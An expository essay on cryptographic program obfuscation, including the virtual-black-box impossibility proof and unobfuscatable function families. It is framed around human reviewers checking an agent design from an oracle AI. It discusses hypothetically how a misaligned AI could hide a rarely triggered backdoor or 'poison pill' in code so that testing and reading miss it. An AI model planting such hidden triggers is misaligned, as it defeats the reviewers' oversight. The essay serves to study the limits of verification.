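# Program obfuscation and what an inspector can learn from a design's code

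## Designs, inspectors and two ways of examining a program

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it by reading it. Programmers have practised it informally for decades, mostly to protect commercial software, and cryptographers have studied it mathematically since about 2001. Their central question is how much a person can learn from a program's complete code when whoever wrote it would prefer them to learn nothing.

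The answer matters to anyone who must approve a system that somebody else designed. The problem is especially acute under one proposal for using advanced AI, which is to build a system that only answers questions, called an oracle, and ask it for help with more capable systems. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests that an oracle could help researchers design independent agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a plan for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, lists building smarter AIs safely among that system's main uses.

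Suppose such a system, when asked for a safe successor, returns a working agent specification, which is a complete, ready-to-run set of files containing code, instructions and perhaps trained weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). A reviewer, who may be a person or an organization, must then decide whether anyone may use it. The online essay *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* imagines a nearly identical request for the source code of an AI with the right goals, in a form as easy as possible to verify. Its author concedes that a capable system with the wrong goals would send back something that looks just as helpful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology that carries "undetectable" poison pills. "Undetectable" is a strong word, and we can use cryptography to work out when it is justified.

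A design is any complete, runnable description of a system, and an inspector is any efficient procedure that examines a design and answers a question about it. The mathematics does not depend on who or what wrote the design.

### Functions, programs and access

A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. A program is one of infinitely many descriptions of how to compute a function. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) prints a ten-line program with a subroutine that takes a number and searches for two primes that add up to it. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, then on those numbers the subroutine computes the same function as a one-line program that always answers "True", despite having very different code. The full program prints "Hello world!" only if the conjecture is false. A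 reader can therefore see all ten lines, which were not written to confuse anyone, and still be unable to tell whether the program will ever print anything.

Black-box access to a program means only being able to run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs. Cryptographers also call this "oracle access", a term unrelated to oracle AI. White-box access also includes the program's full description. AI auditors use the same terms. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) observe that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on black-box access, and that access to the weights and internal computations allows stronger attacks and closer interpretation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under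 audit.

These positions are compatible. An inspector who has the code can also run it, so white-box access never reveals less than black-box access. How much more it reveals depends on how the code was written, and a designer who expects an inspection can try to write it so that it reveals very little more.

### What a designer might hide

Designers have hidden, or might want to hide, three different things. One is how the design works. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Alice, who discovers a faster way to factor integers. She wants to sell Bob a program that breaks RSA, an encryption system that anyone able to factor large numbers can defeat. Bob may know everything about what the program does, but Alice wants to keep her factoring method secret.

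A design can also contain a secret. Barak gives the example of a program that he could leave with a colleague while on vacation. It contains the key to all his encrypted email but decrypts only the messages about one urgent project. The colleague must be able to run the program without being able to extract the key.

The last is rare behavior, and for a reviewer it is the most worrying. Barak and colleagues use a very simple function of this sort. Pick two strings of k bits, α and β, and define

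C_{α,β}(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.

The function returns a string of zeros on every input except α, for which it returns β. If the zeros were sensible conduct and β were something harmful, the function would be an agent with a backdoor triggered by α.

The theory treats these cases differently because they relate differently to the function the program computes. A method belongs only to the program. Another program could compute the same function without it, so a rewriting could in principle remove every trace of it. Rare behavior is part of the function, so any faithful rewriting must preserve it, and it stays hidden only as long as nobody runs the input that triggers it. A stored secret can belong to either the program or the function. Barak points out that no obfuscation can help if a program prints its author's credit card number on input 0, but a good obfuscator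 should certainly remove a card number that appears only in a comment. The email key lies in between, since the program's outputs depend on it but running the program does not reveal it. The best-known theorem in the subject concerns secrets of this kind.

### What testing finds

A reviewer's most natural move is to test the design heavily. Take a design that accepts 64-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them, which the designer chose at random. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible inputs. If the reviewer runs a billion different random tests, the chance of hitting the bad one is

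10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 5 in 100 billion. For an even chance the reviewer would have to cover half of all inputs, which at a billion tests a second takes some 290 years. And 64 bits is short. One sentence of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, already comes to 800.

A billion clean runs still provide some evidence. If more than 3 in a billion inputs caused trouble, the chance of seeing no trouble would be under 5 percent, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the bad share is smaller than that. This is reassuring if the inputs in actual use resemble the test inputs, but it doesn't protect against somebody who knows α and sends it. Barak illustrates this in a plain-language essay with an imaginary "hopeful adder", a routine that usually returns the sum of its two inputs. After many hours of trouble-free trials, it would be reasonable to rely on the adder in ordinary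 use, but not to trust a security module that passed the same trials, because an attacker will look for exactly the odd inputs that the testers never thought of.

Sampling works better for checking an oracle's answers than for checking an agent specification. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends checking a random selection of an oracle's answers, perhaps a thousand, picked after the oracle has given them all. When there are many answers of similar importance, this gives a good estimate of how far to trust the source. But an agent specification is a single answer, and users will keep giving the agent new inputs for as long as they run it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) states that testing every possible context is impossible and that evaluations that detect nothing wrong provide no guarantee of safety.

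The reviewer therefore wants the code. If the designer wrote the 64-bit example in the obvious way, the reviewer can find the answer within a minute, because one line compares the input with a constant. We need some definitions to determine whether a designer can write the program so that reading it fails too.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A *circuit* is a program written as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes inputs of one fixed length. It has no loops, so it always finishes, in time roughly proportional to the number of gates. Most of the theorems are about circuits because circuits are easier to reason about. An ordinary program with a bounded running time can be converted into a circuit for any one input length.

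A procedure is *efficient* if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of its input, such as n² or n³ steps for n bits. It may toss coins. Trying all n-bit inputs takes 2ⁿ steps, so it is not efficient. The definition is broad enough to include procedures that take n¹⁰⁰ steps, but it is convenient because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure is still efficient.

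The *security parameter*, k, is a number that a designer increases to make a system harder to break. It is often the length of the secret key. Barak and colleagues use the size of the program instead, and note that a designer can always pad a program to get more security.

A probability is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. The probability 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, and 1/k¹⁰ is not, even though 2⁻ᵏ is the larger of the two for k from 2 to 58 and becomes smaller from 59 on. So a proof that an inspector's chance of success is negligible describes what happens as k grows, and a reviewer who wants to know the chance for a particular k has to calculate it separately.

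Two distributions, X and Y, are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient procedure can tell from a sample which of them it came from. More exactly, for every efficient procedure D that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

| Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |

is negligible. The distributions themselves may be very different, so long as only an infeasible computation would show it.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient procedure finds any input with that output, except with negligible probability. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, explain the idea through computer passwords. The machine stores f(password) in its directory instead of the password. At each login it applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. They wanted f to take about a million instructions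 to compute and 10³⁰ or more to invert, so that a thief who steals the directory still cannot log in. A design can hide a trigger input α in the same way. It stores f(α), computes f(x) for each input x, and runs a special branch if the two values match. Anyone who reads the code can see that some input opens the branch, but cannot work out which.

A *pseudorandom function* is a function with a secret key. If the key is chosen at random, someone who can only query the function, even as often as their computing resources allow, cannot distinguish it from a function whose outputs are all random. With the key, they can predict every output. This makes pseudorandom functions an especially clear example of how much more someone can learn from a program's description than from running it.

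### Hardness as an assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open problem of whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Checking whether f(x) = y is easy for a one-way function, so if P equals NP, finding x is also easy and the function is not one-way. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". Analysts quoted in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) noted that even a proof that P differs from NP would leave room for faster attacks on any particular system.

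The problem was still open in late November 2026. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a machine-checkable proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not by itself separate P from NP, and that there was as yet no public record of a full review by independent mathematicians. Axios also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories were holding back cryptographic discoveries. This claim is hearsay for now, but it points to a problem for reviewers, since a hardness assumption reflects what people have publicly failed to do, and the designer may know more than the public.

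Cryptographers deal with this by proving conditional theorems. When Barak and colleagues write "assuming one-way functions exist", their proof is complete and only the assumption is open. Such a proof typically shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem widely believed to be hard. Barak explains in the essay that, for some digital signature schemes, a method of forging signatures would yield an algorithm for a problem such as factoring large integers. Anyone who doubts such a scheme then has to doubt the hardness of factoring, a problem many people have worked on extensively.

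Assumptions were explicit from the start. Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key in public relied on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which means recovering an exponent from the result of raising a known number to it in modular arithmetic. For a 200-bit prime, the users needed at most 400 multiplications, while an attacker using the best algorithm then known needed about 10³⁰ operations. Diffie and Hellman wrote that they were assuming "for now" that this algorithm was close to the best possible.

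### From the one-way compiler to a theory

Diffie and Hellman also discussed obfuscation in the same 1976 paper. They wanted a pair of procedures, one to encipher and one to decipher, such that anyone could have the enciphering program without being able to derive the deciphering one. They remarked that it is hard to work out what somebody else's machine-language program does, and that adding "unneeded variables and statements" would make it harder. They thought their scheme needed a "one-way compiler", which would translate a readable program into an incomprehensible one and would be infeasible to run in reverse, but they did not show how to build one.

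For the next 25 years, obfuscation was mostly a craft and sometimes a sport. The winner of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, which Barak and colleagues reprint, translates between ordinary text and Morse code, but its source looks like random characters. Attackers broke many commercial schemes, including the scrambling system on DVDs. Barak describes in his essay the usual cycle, in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody else breaks it, and the builders try again or lobby for a law against breaking it. He attributes these failures to "fuzzy" security. The makers had never stated what an attacker was supposed to be unable to do, so nobody had a specific claim to prove, or to refute before the damage was done.

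The formal study of obfuscation is generally traced to a paper that Barak and six co-authors first presented in 2001. They credit earlier work, including stronger definitions by Hada and a study by Goldreich and Ostrovsky of software protection that relies on special hardware. Their obfuscator is an efficient, randomized compiler that turns a program P into a program O(P) with the same function and, in some sense, an unintelligible text. The paper proves that no obfuscator can satisfy the most natural precise definition of "unintelligible" for every program. It also proposes a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, to which the proof does not apply.

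## The virtual black box and the proof that it cannot be had for every program

Barak compares a perfectly obfuscated program to one sealed inside a physical box with a keyboard and a screen. Customers can type in whatever they like and read the answers, but they cannot open the box. Customers who receive the obfuscated program have its complete code, but the code is no more useful to them than the keyboard and screen would be. A program obfuscated this well is called a *virtual black box*, or VBB. Barak and colleagues went on to prove that no obfuscator can turn every program into one.

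### The three conditions

Barak and colleagues require three things of an obfuscator O that turns a circuit C into another circuit, O(C).

*Same function.* O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.

*Polynomial slowdown* requires that there be a polynomial p such that the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C. Without this limit, the obfuscator could print a table of every input with its output. The table would reveal nothing about the method that produced it, but it would be too large to use. For 128-bit inputs, it would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows.

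*Virtual black box.* For every efficient inspector A there are an efficient simulator S and a negligible function ε such that, for all circuits C,

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ ε(|C|).

The inspector A receives the rewritten code and outputs 0 or 1. The superscript C means that the simulator S can run C on inputs of its choice, but it never sees any code. It is otherwise given only a string of |C| ones, a standard way to tell it the size of C and allow it enough time to work. The probabilities are over the random choices of O, A and S. If the difference between them is negligible, S could have learned by running C whatever A learned from the rewritten code.

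Under this condition, the simulator S may depend on the inspector A, but it must work for every circuit. A stricter definition would require a single universal simulator that imitates all inspectors. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proves that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for all circuits, then no obfuscator can meet this stricter definition for a very wide range of functions, including every family of pseudorandom functions. The paper reaches the same conclusion for inspectors that receive extra information in advance, even if that information depends only on the publicly known family and not on the particular circuit. Barak and colleagues require neither a universal simulator nor security against inspectors with extra information, so their definition is easier to satisfy and harder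 to prove impossible to satisfy.

The definition also does not require the obfuscator O to be efficient. A procedure that took a thousand years on each program would count, as long as the program it produced was not too large.

### Why only yes-or-no answers

Barak and colleagues considered four possible demands and chose the weakest, in which the inspector outputs a single bit, though a real attacker would rather have a key or a readable copy of the program.

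The strongest demand is that, whatever text A produces after reading O(C), S must produce something that no efficient procedure can tell apart from it. No obfuscator can meet this demand for all programs, for a trivial reason. A can output O(C) unchanged. S then has to write a program that does what C does, using only queries, and it can't do this if C is a pseudorandom function. This shows only that an inspector who is given O(C) has a working program. A slightly looser demand, in which A tries to produce something that stands in a chosen relation to C, fails in the same way, because "agrees with C on many random inputs" is such a relation.

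The two remaining demands concern facts about C. In one, A tries to compute a particular fact, such as the value of a stored key. In the other, A only answers a yes-or-no question. An obfuscator that met any of the three stronger demands would also meet the yes-or-no demand, so a proof that no obfuscator can meet the yes-or-no demand rules out all four.

Yes-or-no questions still cover a good deal. An inspector that could read a stored key could also tell whether its first bit is 1, so an obfuscator that hides the first bit also prevents the inspector from reading the whole key. Even so, Barak and colleagues note that their definition is already too weak for many of the intended uses of obfuscation. Their proof also covers a variant that looks weaker still, which compares how well A can tell the rewritten forms of two circuits apart with how well S can tell the circuits apart by querying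 them.

### Two programs

For some functions, having the code never helps an inspector more than being able to query the program. If a program adds a fixed secret number to its input, one query at 0 reveals the number, and anyone can then write the program. A counterexample therefore needs a function that nobody can learn by querying it. The backdoor function C from the previous section meets this requirement. It returns β on the secret input α and zeros on every other input, where α and β are random strings of k bits.

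Barak and colleagues pair it with a second program, D, whose input is itself a program. D contains the same two secrets and checks whether the program it receives maps one to the other:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

In the terms of a review, D is a checking tool that knows the backdoor's trigger.

As written, D never answers if P runs forever. To fix this, D runs P for a limited number of steps and outputs 0 if P has not finished by then. The limit must be high enough for any rewritten version of C to finish, and the slowdown condition guarantees that such a limit exists. If C takes 10k steps, O(C) takes at most p(10k) for a fixed polynomial p, so D can run P for p(10k) steps.

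Now suppose that somebody obfuscates both programs and hands over O(C) and O(D). Consider an inspector that simply runs the second on the first:

A(P, Q) = Q(P).

O(D) computes the same function as D, so it checks whether its input maps α to β. O(C) computes the same function as C, so it does map α to β. The inspector runs O(D) on O(C) and therefore always outputs 1, whatever the obfuscator did to the two texts. The inspector does not need to understand either text. It uses only the fact that a program is text that another program can take as input, and someone who can only query C has no such text to pass on.

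A simulator that always outputs 1 would match this inspector perfectly, so this does not yet refute anything. Barak and colleagues therefore add a third program, Z, which outputs zeros on every input. Given O(Z) and O(D), the inspector outputs 0 unless β is all zeros, which is unlikely. The inspector can therefore tell C from Z, and a successful simulator would have to do the same by querying.

We can work out its chances for secrets of 128 bits. A query to C gives a nonzero answer only if the simulator happens to choose α, and the probability of that is 2⁻¹²⁸. A query to D is no more promising. The simulator has to submit a program that maps α to β, and whatever program it submits, only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of β fits. So each query, to either program, has a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ of producing anything but zeros. If the simulator makes 2⁶⁰ queries, which would take more than 36 years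 at a billion a second, its total chance is at most about

2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹.

The holder of the code succeeds with a single run.

Unless the simulator is that lucky, it receives only zeros whether it queries C or Z, so it must output 1 with practically the same probability, q, in both cases. The inspector outputs 1 with probability 1 for C and practically 0 for Z. The simulator's error is then 1 − q for C and q for Z. These errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, which is not negligible. Hence no obfuscator can hide every pair of programs.

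The VBB definition applies to one program at a time and does not cover an inspector who holds several. The result for pairs shows that even if an obfuscator could hide C or D from an inspector who had only that program, it could not hide them from one who had both.

### From two programs to one

To refute the definition itself, we need a single program that leaks. Barak and colleagues get one by joining C and D with a selector bit:

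F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

Querying F is equivalent to querying C and D separately, so the simulator gains nothing. The inspector loses nothing either, because it can make two working programs from O(F) by fixing the selector bit at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other. It doesn't need to know which lines of the scrambled text came from C and which from D. It then runs the copy fixed at 1 on the copy fixed at 0, and gets 1. The comparison program G is made in the same way from Z and D, and on it the inspector gets 0 except with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The calculation for pairs applies unchanged.

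This completes the proof for ordinary programs, which theorists represent as Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. Barak and colleagues let the simulator set how many steps each run may take, because someone with the code could stop or time the program, but the proof still holds.

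### Why circuits are harder

The argument so far fails for circuits because they take inputs of one fixed length. Suppose D accepts inputs of 10,000 bits. Then F has at least 10,000 input wires, so its description is longer than 10,000 bits. Obfuscation can enlarge the circuit further, say to a million gates. When the inspector fixes the selector bit at 0, the resulting circuit computes the very simple function C, but it still has about a million gates because the inspector cannot tell which ones are unnecessary. That circuit does not fit into D's 10,000-bit input.

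Giving D a longer input does not help either once C and D are joined into F. The longer input makes F larger, which makes O(F) larger, so O(F) is again too big for D's input. A longer input does work when C and D are separate programs, because the size of O(C) depends only on C, and D can have an input long enough to hold it.

The impossibility result for circuits is stronger than the one for ordinary programs. An obfuscator for ordinary programs could also be used on circuits, by writing the circuit as a program, obfuscating that, and converting the result back into a circuit. The impossibility result for ordinary programs therefore does not by itself rule out an obfuscator for circuits. Circuits also look easier to obfuscate, because the obfuscator knows in advance how long their inputs and outputs are.

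The solution of Barak and colleagues is to redesign D so that it never has to take in a whole circuit. The inspector keeps the circuit and works through it one gate at a time, and D helps with each gate. The bits on the wires stay encrypted under a key, K, that only D contains, so D can help without giving away α. The new D offers three services:

- Asked for bit number i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
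- Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts both bits, applies the operation, and returns a new encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and compares them with β. If they match, it returns α, and otherwise it returns zeros.

A simple encryption method is good enough. To encrypt a bit b, pick a random string r and output the pair

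(r, f_K(r) ⊕ b),

where f_K is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output and ⊕ means "flip the bit if the other one is 1". Someone with the key can compute f_K(r) and undo the flip. To anyone else, f_K(r) looks like a coin toss, and so does the encrypted bit. Because r is different each time, two encryptions of the same bit have no visible connection. There is one technicality, which is that a circuit has no coins to toss. The redesigned D gets its "random" strings by applying another pseudorandom function to whatever input it receives.

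An inspector who holds O(F) splits the circuit into two copies as before, one that computes C and one that computes D. It gets encryptions of all k bits of α from the D copy and uses them as the encrypted inputs of the C copy. It then goes through the C copy gate by gate, sending D the type of each gate and the encrypted values on its incoming wires, and getting back the encrypted value on its outgoing wire. At the end it has encryptions of the bits of C(α), though it has never seen α and cannot read any of the values along the way. It submits these encryptions to the comparison service. Since C(α) = β, they match, and D returns α unencrypted. The inspector then runs the C copy on α and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros.

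If the circuit came from Z, the final answer is always zeros and the inspector outputs 0. If it came from C, the inspector outputs 1 unless β is all zeros.

Every message to D is short, however large the circuit is. For 128-bit secrets and a copy with a million gates, the inspector makes 128 requests for encrypted inputs, a million for the gates and one for the comparison. Each request requires running a circuit of about a million gates, so the total is roughly 10¹² gate operations, or about 17 minutes at a billion operations per second.

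This resembles fully homomorphic encryption, in which anybody can compute on encrypted data without the key. Barak recounts that nobody had a plausible scheme until Craig Gentry's in 2009. The 2001 proof doesn't need one, since D contains the key and does the decrypting itself.

We still have to check that D does not reveal too much to someone who can only query it. A simulator can request the same encrypted bits of α and have D combine them. But the simulator doesn't have C's gates to work through, so it can only run C as a whole on unencrypted inputs, and it can't use an encryption of α in place of α.

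The proof of this removes or alters D's services one by one. The comparison service returns only zeros unless it receives encryptions of the bits of β. The other two services do not depend on β, so the simulator would have to guess it, and the proof can ignore the comparison service with negligible error. Next, suppose that D answered every request to combine two bits with an encryption of 0, regardless of the true result. If an efficient simulator behaved noticeably differently after this change, it could be used to break the encryption. The same holds if D replaces its encryptions of the bits of α with encryptions of zeros. After these changes, nothing the simulator receives depends on α, so it can only guess α, with a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being right. Since none of the changes made a noticeable difference, its chance of finding α from the real D is also negligible.

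The figure of 2⁻⁶⁸ does not apply to this version. It came from counting possible secrets, but the simulator's chances here also depend on how hard the encryption is to break, which a designer would have to estimate separately for each choice of f.

### The theorem, with and without its assumption

The secure private-key encryption that D needs exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues therefore prove in their main theorem that if one-way functions exist, no obfuscator, even one that takes unlimited time, satisfies the VBB definition for all circuits.

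For efficient obfuscators, the proof does not need to assume that one-way functions exist, because such an obfuscator would itself provide one. For a random string α and a random bit b, let C be the small circuit that outputs b on input α and 0 on everything else. Let f be the function that takes α, b and the obfuscator's coin tosses, and returns the obfuscated version of C. Since the obfuscator is efficient, f is easy to compute. Inverting f means finding some α, b and coin tosses that produce a given obfuscated circuit, and any correct solution must include the right b, because changing b would change the function that the circuit computes. But someone who can only query the circuit will almost certainly never try α, and so cannot guess b noticeably better than by tossing a coin. By the VBB condition, neither can someone who reads the obfuscated circuit. So nobody can efficiently invert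 f, which makes it a one-way function.

If an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way functions would also exist, and they would provide the encryption needed to defeat the obfuscator. Therefore no efficient obfuscator can exist, whether or not one-way functions do.

| Programs to hide | Obfuscators ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (Turing machines) | All, however slow | None |
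| Circuits | All, however slow | One-way functions exist |
| Circuits | Efficient ones | None |

The only case left open is an obfuscator for circuits that takes more than polynomial time, in a world without one-way functions. This case is of little practical interest, and secure private-key encryption would not exist in that world either.

The circuit proof also relies on the inspector having all the gates. Barak and colleagues describe an imaginary setting in which efficient circuit obfuscators do exist. Every program in it can consult a shared facility that stores any circuit under a random label and, given a label and an input, runs the circuit and returns the output. The obfuscated program is then just a label and an instruction to consult the facility. An inspector working through it gate by gate finds one enormous gate, which D cannot evaluate on encrypted bits. They offer this setting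 as evidence that their theorem is not trivial. Similarly, if a real design sends its inputs to a remote server and prints what comes back, the reviewer does not have a complete description of it, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding whatever runs on the server.

### What the theorem rules out

Barak and colleagues proved that no single procedure, O, turns every program into a virtual black box. Whatever procedure a designer adopts, the rewritten code of some programs reveals something that queries would not. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) restates the result by calling VBB obfuscation "not achievable in general". The result does not show that all programs, or even most, reveal something when they are rewritten.

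The 2001 proof covers obfuscators whose output is an ordinary program. It left open whether an obfuscator could get around the theorem by turning a circuit into a quantum state, which users would run with a fixed public procedure. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the impossibility to such obfuscators.

But some programs can be hidden. The easiest are those whose functions anyone can learn by querying, such as a program that adds a fixed number to its input. The obfuscator queries the program, works out the function, and writes a new program that computes it. The new code cannot reveal anything that queries would not, because the obfuscator used only queries to write it.

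Point functions are more useful. A point function outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others, as a password check does. *Limits of Obfuscation*, the abstract of a talk, credits Canetti and Wee with an obfuscator for them. Researchers still define the goal in almost the same way. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) requires a point-function obfuscator to ensure that, for every inspector with a one-bit output, some simulator with only query access does as well up to a negligible gap. The main difference is that both may use quantum computers. The paper labels this guarantee "single-program", so it does not cover an inspector who examines several obfuscated programs together. Barak mentions another positive result, for functions that check whether certain input bits have required values.

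These exceptions matter to a reviewer worried about backdoors. In the counterexample, C behaves like a backdoor and by itself is very close to a point function. The joined program reveals its secret only because it also contains D, which recognizes the backdoor in other programs and, in the circuit version, outputs the trigger to anyone who demonstrates the backdoor. A designer hiding a backdoor would have no reason to include D. The theorem shows that some programs cannot be obfuscated this way, but it does not guarantee that a reviewer who reads carefully will find whatever a designer has hidden.

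An obfuscator fails the virtual black box definition if the rewritten code helps an inspector answer even one yes-or-no question, though the rest of the program may be impossible to follow. Barak and colleagues say that their result leaves room for making programs unintelligible in some other precise sense, and that such a method could still be useful for protecting software.

They also concede that they prove the theorem with a "somewhat contrived counterexample", which they say is usual for impossibility results. Nobody would write F except to defeat an obfuscator. Still, they are not very hopeful that a general method could fail on F and yet work on all the programs that people actually want to protect. They consider the VBB approach to general-purpose obfuscation "inherently flawed". They point out that limiting it to simpler programs would not fix it, because F is hardly more complex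 than a pseudorandom function, and a class of programs too simple to include F would also exclude much of cryptography. The abstract of *Limits of Obfuscation* also calls the 2001 example contrived, but argues further that general classes of functions that people would like to obfuscate cannot be obfuscated either.

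## Which behaviors cannot be hidden and which can

Whether a designer can hide something in a program depends mostly on the function it computes. For some functions, anyone who has a working program can extract the secret, however the designer wrote it. For others, anyone who can run the program can learn the whole function from a modest number of queries, so nothing can be hidden. For a third group, which includes password checks, cryptographers can write code that reveals nothing beyond its answers. Nobody has sorted all useful functions into these groups. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the division between programs that can be turned into virtual black boxes and those that cannot was "still not well understood".

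### Functions that leak from any working program

The impossibility proof shows that every obfuscator fails on some program. Barak and colleagues use the same ingredients to build a single family of functions on which all obfuscators fail, and fail badly. A family of circuits is *unobfuscatable* if it has three properties:

- *Efficiency.* Anyone can quickly pick a random circuit C from the family, and C is of moderate size.
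- *A secret that looks random to queries.* Each C has a secret string, π(C). No efficient procedure S that can only query C can tell π(C) from a random string z of the same length. In symbols, | Pr[S^C(π(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(z) = 1] | is negligible.
- *Recoverable source.* One efficient procedure, given any circuit that computes the same function as C, outputs C itself.

The last property means that the inspector can recover the designer's original circuit, gate for gate, from any rewriting of it.

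To build such a family, Barak and colleagues start from the programs C and D of the previous section. C returns β on the secret input α and zeros elsewhere, and D helps anyone who holds a circuit that maps α to β to find α. They pick another random string, γ, and add a component E:

E(x) = (D, γ) if x = α, and zeros otherwise.

On input α, E prints a complete listing of D together with γ, the family's secret string. An inspector who has a scrambled program that computes all three components can make three copies of it, one for each component, and run the D copy on the C copy to find α. Running the C copy on α gives β, and running the E copy on α gives γ and the listing of D. The inspector now has everything needed to write out the original program. Someone who can only query the program has a negligible chance of ever trying α, so they will almost certainly see only zeros from E, and γ remains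 practically indistinguishable from a random string.

The construction needs one-way functions. It rules out even obfuscators that have to succeed on only a small (but not negligible) fraction of the family, or that have to hide only one agreed bit of γ from one agreed inspector.

Barak and colleagues also rule out obfuscators that deliver occasionally wrong programs, provided that for every input, the probability of an error on that input, over the obfuscator's coin tosses, is at most ε. They set this limit for each input separately because a program can be right on almost all inputs and still be unacceptable. For example, a signature checker that rejects every digital signature is right on practically every input that an outsider could produce, but nobody would accept it.

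Small errors can defeat the original attack because its queries to D depend on how the C copy is wired. An obfuscator could choose a wiring, work out which queries the attack will make, and place its few errors on those queries. Barak and colleagues respond by redesigning D so that the inspector contributes fresh randomness to each request and gets back a fresh random encryption. Each query then depends on the wiring only through two hidden bits and one of 16 logical operations. That gives 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possibilities, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 64ε. For a C copy with a million gates, the chance of any wrong answer is at most about 64 million times ε, so the attack succeeds at least half the time if ε is below roughly 8 in a billion. Barak and colleagues left open what happens if the delivered program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from some fixed distribution.

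If factoring certain large integers is hard, even some families of simple circuits are unobfuscatable. These circuits are built from threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, and they have a fixed number of layers however long the input is.

The family can also be planted inside useful cryptography. A digital signature scheme has a secret key SK for signing and a public key for checking signatures. Barak and colleagues take any secure scheme, add a random member C of the unobfuscatable family to the secret key, and change the signature on a message m to

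( S_SK(m), C(m), SK ⊕ π(C) ).

The checker looks only at S_SK(m), the ordinary signature. An outsider who collects signatures sees some of C's answers, along with the key SK masked by a string that looks random, so the modified scheme is as secure as the original. But anyone who obtains a working signing program, however scrambled, can rebuild C, compute π(C) and unmask the key. Similar changes produce encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions that are secure against queries but whose keys can be recovered from any working code. So no obfuscator can serve as Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler for every secure encryption scheme, though public-key encryption can be built in other ways.

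### Inspectors who already know something

All these functions are artificial, and a designer could avoid them. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, set out to show that natural functions resist hiding too when the inspector has some information besides the program. They argue that a real inspector nearly always has such information. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob two obfuscated programs that contain the same key, one to decrypt her messages about travel and the other to decrypt those about recruiting. A guarantee about each program alone does not cover what Bob can learn from the two together.

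Their results concern functions with high *pseudo-entropy*. Roughly, a family of functions has high pseudo-entropy if there is a list of inputs whose outputs seem to contain a lot of true randomness to anyone who can query the function only on other inputs. Every family of pseudorandom functions qualifies. Secure encryption schemes and randomized signature schemes also qualify if they get their randomness from a secret pseudorandom function.

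The proofs depend on the fact that true randomness cannot be compressed. Suppose the obfuscated program is a million bits long and I contains 1,000,100 inputs with one output bit each. If the outputs were random, there would be 2^1,000,100 equally likely lists of them. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so the chance that any of them reproduces the list is below 2⁻⁹⁹. For a pseudorandom function, a short program does exist, and the inspector with the obfuscated code already has one, but nobody can produce one from queries alone because doing so would expose the function as not random.

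Goldwasser and Kalai turn this advantage into a leaked bit by giving the inspector a lock that contains a secret bit b and releases it only to someone who submits a program of at most a million bits that agrees with the function on I. An inspector with the obfuscated program can open the lock, but one with only query access cannot, provided that the lock does not reveal b in some other way. To guarantee this, the lock must itself be well hidden, so they prove only that either locks of this general type cannot be hidden from inspectors with such side information, or no family with high pseudo-entropy can be.

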